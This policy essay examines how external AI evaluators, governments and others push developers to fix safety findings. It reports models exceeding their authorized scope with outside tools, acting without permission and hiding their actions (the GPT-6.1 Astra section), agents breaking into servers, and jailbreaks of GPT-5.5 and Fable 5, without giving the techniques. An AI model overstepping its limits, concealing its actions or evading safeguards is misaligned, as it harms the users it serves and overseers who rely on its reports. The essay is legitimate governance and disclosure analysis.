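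Project Zero counts a flaw as fixed whether or not the vendor thanks anyone. If the web-shop vendor quietly added the missing check to its next update, that would count as a fix for Project Zero but not as a response under the Belfer Center's definition. Vendors commonly publish security notices and credit the finder, but a software finder doesn't need either to confirm a fix, because anyone with the new version can change the order number and see whether a stranger's receipt still appears.

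Repeating a test on a chatbot is less conclusive. If the model now refuses a request it used to answer, the developer may have retrained it or added a filter, or the model may have answered differently by chance. The developer may also have changed how it treats the tester. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of requests about cyber attacks. A tester who spends weeks trying to break the safeguards could easily end up with such an account, and would then see refusals that other customers don't.

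A fair comparison would need a log like Project Zero's for AI findings, recording when each report reached the developer, how the developer replied, and the result of a later test under agreed conditions. Without one, outsiders can't tell a developer that quietly fixes everything from one that ignores the reports.

### Changes that OpenAI credits to outsiders

OpenAI has described several cases in which outside testing led to changes. The clearest is from July 2025, when the US centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave the centre early access, which helped its specialists understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the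 user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

That is as good a response as any on Project Zero's list, and there is no sign that the centre threatened to publish anything. These were ordinary software flaws in a new product, easy to fix and very embarrassing if criminals found them first. Like the shop vendor, OpenAI stood to lose more by leaving the flaws in place than by patching them, so a private report was enough.

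According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, specialists at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI later updated its safeguards. Here too there is no sign that the institute threatened to publish, and it announced the jailbreak as part of its normal reporting.

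That finding's effect on later models is harder to trace. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6's safeguards in *Path to Astra* credits "intensive automated red-teaming", meaning attacks by other AI systems, for better coverage of universal jailbreaks. It also says that OpenAI retests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The British jailbreak may well be among them, but the account doesn't name their sources. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is no more specific. It attributes the model's improved resistance to training and to a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". An outsider whose discovery led to part of that improvement would have trouble proving it.

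OpenAI has also taken outside advice on its testing methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI had outside reviewers examine its methods and results over several weeks. They pointed out gaps that mattered to the release decision, and OpenAI changed the retraining procedure. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

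OpenAI's public reply to the gpt-oss reviewers is the best model among these cases, because readers can see what OpenAI refused as well as what it conceded. It probably wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition, though, since the reviewers changed a test and not the model or its safeguards. The reviewers also had little to threaten OpenAI with, because OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish and had invited these reviewers to comment before it made a decision.

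Some of OpenAI's other statements are too general to check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes' work on capabilities and biological-misuse safeguards with "concrete improvements in our systems" but doesn't identify any. The claim may be true, but a reader can't tell whether the institutes found a serious flaw or suggested a better filter setting.

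All of these accounts come from cooperative work, and most come from the developer, which has little reason to publicize reports it didn't act on. They do show that a developer can act quickly on an outside finding without being threatened, at least when the remedy requires little sacrifice, since none of these cases involved giving up a product.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

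According to Android Authority's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which summarized the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The model went beyond its assignment in using outside tools and services, didn't ask permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

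OpenAI had already delayed parts of the development and release of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, after internal evaluations suggested that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The delay lasted several weeks while OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Separately, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

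OpenAI is willing to make substantial sacrifices in response to a safety finding, but the findings that had this effect came from inside the company. One reason may be that the consequences of failing an internal test are set in advance. For the Astra models, OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. If a model fails, anyone who wants to go ahead has to argue for an exception. An outside evaluator's report usually doesn't halt work by default, so someone inside the company has to argue for stopping.

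Internal testers also work earlier, before the company has announced a release date, and can compare a new model with the last one under the same conditions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that they run most of the tests cited in system cards. Most bad results would therefore come from internal testers even if companies treated every tester alike.

The decision may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so customers still had a very capable model. The new version's main selling point was that it could handle more work without human help. An agent that exceeds its instructions and conceals what it did is a poor product for that purpose, so OpenAI's commercial interest was unusually close to the public's.

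They are further apart when customers will pay for a dangerous capability. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber attacks, it released the model with stronger safeguards and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. That may have been the right decision, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI would withdraw a profitable model because an outsider had confirmed what it could do.

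### Turning access into evidence

If internal tests carry more weight, developers could bring evaluators inside. In September, developers promised to do this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published on 24 September, indicates in its title that access is not enough, and considers how to make the results useful.

If an evaluator spent six weeks in a developer's offices and reported that the model sometimes misleads its users, an engineer would want to know which version misled them, how often, on what tasks and with what tools. The behaviour may be impossible to reproduce if the company has since replaced the test setup, and a manager who wants to launch on time could then reasonably call the result inconclusive.

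OpenAI has listed what a serious assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. An evaluator who discloses all this leaves a developer fewer excuses not to act. But the developer controls several of these items. It can provide an outdated version or too little computing time, and the evaluator's report will reflect those limits.

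On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on what embedded evaluation would need to be credible. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access. They also wanted companies to bring in several organizations and encourage them to say where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. A developer can dismiss one evaluator's result as a quirk of method, but that is harder when a second team gets the same result with different methods.

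Developers can leave even good evidence unanswered. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) favours publishing evaluators' recommendations together with the developer's responses, so that outsiders can examine both. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss. A detailed report helps more than a summary because readers can judge whether the proposed action would deal with the problem. If every developer published its responses, a later count like the Belfer Center's could distinguish refusals from unreported fixes.

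An exit clause like the one METR offered for its Frontier Risk Report would weaken this arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such a clause lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public. A developer that stays to the end can also reject every recommendation. Its reasons would be on record, but the evaluator could not make it act on the recommendations.

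## Reporting to those who can compel a developer

An evaluator can't order a developer to act, but a government may be able to. An evaluator who can't safely publish a finding can therefore threaten to report it to a government that can compel the developer to fix the problem, unless the developer fixes it first.

A confidential report to a regulator doesn't teach beginners how to get a weapon out of a model, so an evaluator who cares about the public can usually carry out this threat without making things worse. The drawback is that the evaluator now relies on somebody else. The threat needs:

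1. A recipient with the authority to make the developer act.
2. A secure way to send that recipient the evidence.
3. A right to report despite a confidentiality agreement.
4. A reason to expect the recipient to act.

The invented figures for the dangerous capability show how much stronger this threat could be. The better filter costs 250, so the developer wouldn't buy it to avoid a verdict that would cost it 200. But a forced withdrawal would cost it 5,000. If the developer thinks a report to the government carries more than a 5 per cent chance of a withdrawal order, and that the filter would prevent the order, it will pay for the filter.

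The same threat won't persuade the developer to withdraw the model voluntarily. Withdrawing it costs 5,000 for certain, while waiting for an order costs 5,000 only if the order comes. A fine for waiting could change the developer's decision, but with a 50 per cent chance of an order, the fine would have to exceed another 5,000. For the gravest findings, the evaluator therefore needs an actual order.

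### Amazon's report on Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defence, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

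Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

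Both sides place the outside finding near the start of these events. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amodei had argued that the bypass was narrow.

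Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns. Both accounts could be true if Amazon's call prompted the evaluation, though officials would then have had less than a day to do it. Kessler said such assessments come from the US centre that tests AI models. Anthropic says researchers from that centre have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This makes an emergency order harder to explain, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

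It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. None of these accounts mentions Amazon giving Anthropic a private deadline first. The case is therefore good evidence of what a report to officials can do, but weaker evidence of what threatening to make one can do.

The officials made their own threat, and it failed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. Anthropic may have doubted that anyone would impose such a drastic remedy for what it considered a minor bypass.

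Anthropic's view of the bypass had some support. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic chose Moussouris and had a strong incentive to play the finding down. But if it was right, the first time the US government used export controls to halt a widely used commercial model, it was responding to one of the milder findings an outsider could have made.

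The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In the Belfer Center's study, only one finding had led to binding action by policymakers.

### What an export control can compel

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and Americans lost access as a side effect. A developer that could check nationality might have kept selling a dangerous model to American citizens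 in the United States.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export control laws to the mere use of a model.

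Ten days before the letter, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that voluntary path. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By early December, Congress was considering bills that would give the government a clear power to block a dangerous model, but it had not passed any.

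Amazon also had a channel that most evaluators lack. Its chief executive can reach senior officials on a Thursday night, and it says governments often seek its advice on security. A small nonprofit would more likely have to contact the US testing centre and hope someone passed the finding on. If the nonprofit had signed a contract like the ones OpenAI has published, the export-control letter would not have protected it from a lawsuit.

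### The European Commission's powers

European officials have a firmer legal footing. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, get access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

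The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. An outsider's finding can prompt that evaluation but can't replace it. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, may first hold talks with the developer. If the developer promises something in those talks, such as adding a filter, the Commission can make the promise binding.

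The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three ways to report to the AI Office: a complaint tool open to any person or organization, a secure whistleblower tool for people working with a provider, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The office promises to keep reports confidential.

These tools are for reporting violations of the Act, and a model can have a dangerous capability without its developer breaking any rule. An evaluator would therefore have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risk. For the most advanced models, that duty covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, so a developer that ignored a well-documented finding in one of those areas would find it hard to show that it had met the duty.

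The Act protects an evaluator under contract more than American law does. Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it shields them from liability for breaking a confidentiality clause if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation. It is much less certain how far this would help an evaluator in California whose contract is under American law.

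Evaluators can also try to persuade the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support the alert. This partly addresses the unilateralist's curse, since one unusually worried expert can't trigger an alert alone. The panel can hold hearings to gather evidence if at least three members ask for one. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it and may close it without acting, according to SpringLex (2025).

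Whether developers should expect action depends on how the office uses its powers. Christoph, writing before those powers took effect, thought the office had far too few staff for the job. He cited a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's record with large online platforms is mildly encouraging. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers, and Christoph thinks this made other platforms take the rules more seriously. However, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

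The Act's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed, also gives evaluators some help with access. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that they believe match the Code's standards:

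- Evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it, which might suit a minor update.
- They get a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information, for a significant jump in capability.
- They get full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of how little time evaluators get. A definition like theirs would let an evaluator complain about access as well as findings. Companies that don't sign the Code can still sell models in Europe, but the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

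### California, New York and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might cover people like the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. It does not protect a METR evaluator working beside them, because the evaluator would not be the developer's employee.

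The California law also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or other actual harm, so the channel is poorly suited to a finding that a model could help a beginner make a weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also puts the duty to report safety incidents on large developers, who will have 72 hours to do so.

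The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has the specialists to understand a dangerous finding and secure ways to receive one, but no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or change it. OpenAI voluntarily updated its safeguards after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5.

| Recipient | What it can make a developer do | Protection for an outside evaluator bound by a contract |
|---|---|---|
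| US Commerce Department | Get a licence before giving foreigners access to a model | None under the June order |
| European Commission | Reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal | The whistleblower directive, if the report concerns a violation |
| California | Report incidents and keep to its own published safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | None, because the law protects certain employees |
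| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | None |

### Customers, insurers, courts and the press

A large customer can refuse to buy a model until the developer fixes it. In the best-known case of a customer putting this kind of pressure on an AI company, the customer wanted broader use of the models rather than a fix. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought contract terms that would let it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then designated the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic went to court. An evaluator should ask what a customer wants the model for before taking a finding to it.

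Insurers could refuse to cover a developer or charge it more, though there is no well-known case of an insurer forcing a developer to change a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, while others sell specialized cover. Brundage and colleagues hope that businesses will prefer audited models once it is clear who bears the risk, but they doubt that insurance can deal with the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

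Developers have made changes after being sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, though no court had ordered them and it may already have been developing them. A court generally needs someone who has suffered harm, so if a model could help with a weapon but nobody has used it that way, usually nobody can sue.

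Journalists can't compel anybody, but they can act quickly. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The threat of publication worked on Meta much as it had on software vendors, because the passages were embarrassing, easy to delete and of no use to an attacker. A newspaper has the same reasons as an evaluator not to print the details of a method for making a weapon.

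### Proposals for a better channel

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports of AI flaws, pass them to the affected companies and government agencies, and release them to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. An outsider would no longer have to know whom to contact. But the centre's only power over developers would be to publish, as CERT/CC does by default 45 days after a flaw is reported, and a method for making a weapon may never be safe to publish.

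*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed that the US Congress assign a coordinator inside the government to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and outside researchers. The coordinator would pass the serious ones to the agencies responsible for each kind of threat. O'Brien and colleagues found that contracted evaluators then had no whistleblower protection, that there was no clear place in the government to send a voluntary report, and that there was no way to settle disagreements between an evaluator and a developer about how serious a finding was. Someone who got a model to produce nuclear secrets might also have committed a crime by obtaining them.

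One advantage of their scheme doesn't depend on forcing the developer to do anything. In one of their scenarios, a developer finds before release that its model is very good at cyber attacks. Government agencies work with the developer to find and fix flaws in power grids and other critical infrastructure. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. Fixing the infrastructure is something like the workaround that software users could apply while waiting for a patch.

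Part of that scheme now exists. The June 2026 executive order set up an "AI security clearinghouse" where government and industry can cooperate on software vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, as Just Security emphasizes, and the clearinghouse would be of little use to someone with a finding about biology.

Brundage and colleagues propose making reporting a routine part of independent audits. Auditors would examine whole companies, including models in internal use and how managers make safety decisions. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. An auditor whose contract provided for reporting to regulators could do so without breaching it.

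They define four assurance levels to show readers how much an audit can establish. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates are what they thought feasible in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Long-running concealment, or problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
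| 3. High | Several years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, so if a regulator is deciding whether to restrict a product, a reassuring report would be a poor reason to dismiss another evaluator's warning. At the second level, by contrast, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed its release rules.

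### What officials may do with a report

Officials may do nothing because they lack the staff to understand a finding or think something else is more urgent. An evaluator who considers the details too dangerous to publish has little leverage over them. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues listed the lack of deadlines as one of the problems with reporting. An evaluator can at least announce, if its contract allows, that it gave a named authority a serious finding on a certain date, so that others can ask what came of it.

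A government may also want the capability for itself. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, hackers published the agency's exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used that exploit to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A model that finds such flaws is far more useful to an intelligence agency than any single flaw. Governments are probably less tempted when a finding concerns biological weapons, which most of them have renounced by treaty.

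Political motives are harder to rule out. The June order came four months after the supply-chain designation, and a comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was using the law to punish Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, an AI policy specialist who had served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The people who report may have motives too, since Amazon sells its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic. Such motives wouldn't make the finding false, but an evaluator who reports a finding to officials can't control how they use it.

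Published criteria would make abuse easier to spot. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right, and officials who still wanted a withdrawal would have to explain why. The scale needs outside scrutiny because it would apply to the companies writing it, but there is currently no agreed standard for judging an official's demand.

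The most important objection for evaluators is that developers will show less to people who might report them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could discourage companies from being open with the government. Anthropic instead responded by promising officials earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and in October it gave METR access. But Anthropic could hardly refuse the government after what had happened, whereas any developer can decline to invite an evaluator with a reputation for reporting developers to Washington or Brussels.

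If the law required all evaluators to report their most serious findings, developers would lose most of their reason to pick a discreet one. A developer could then avoid a report only by having no outside evaluator, which is harder for companies that have signed the European Code. Evaluators also couldn't offer silence in exchange for a fix, just as Project Zero's researchers no longer can under their new deadlines. The developer could still decide whether to have a fix in place when the regulator first hears of the problem.
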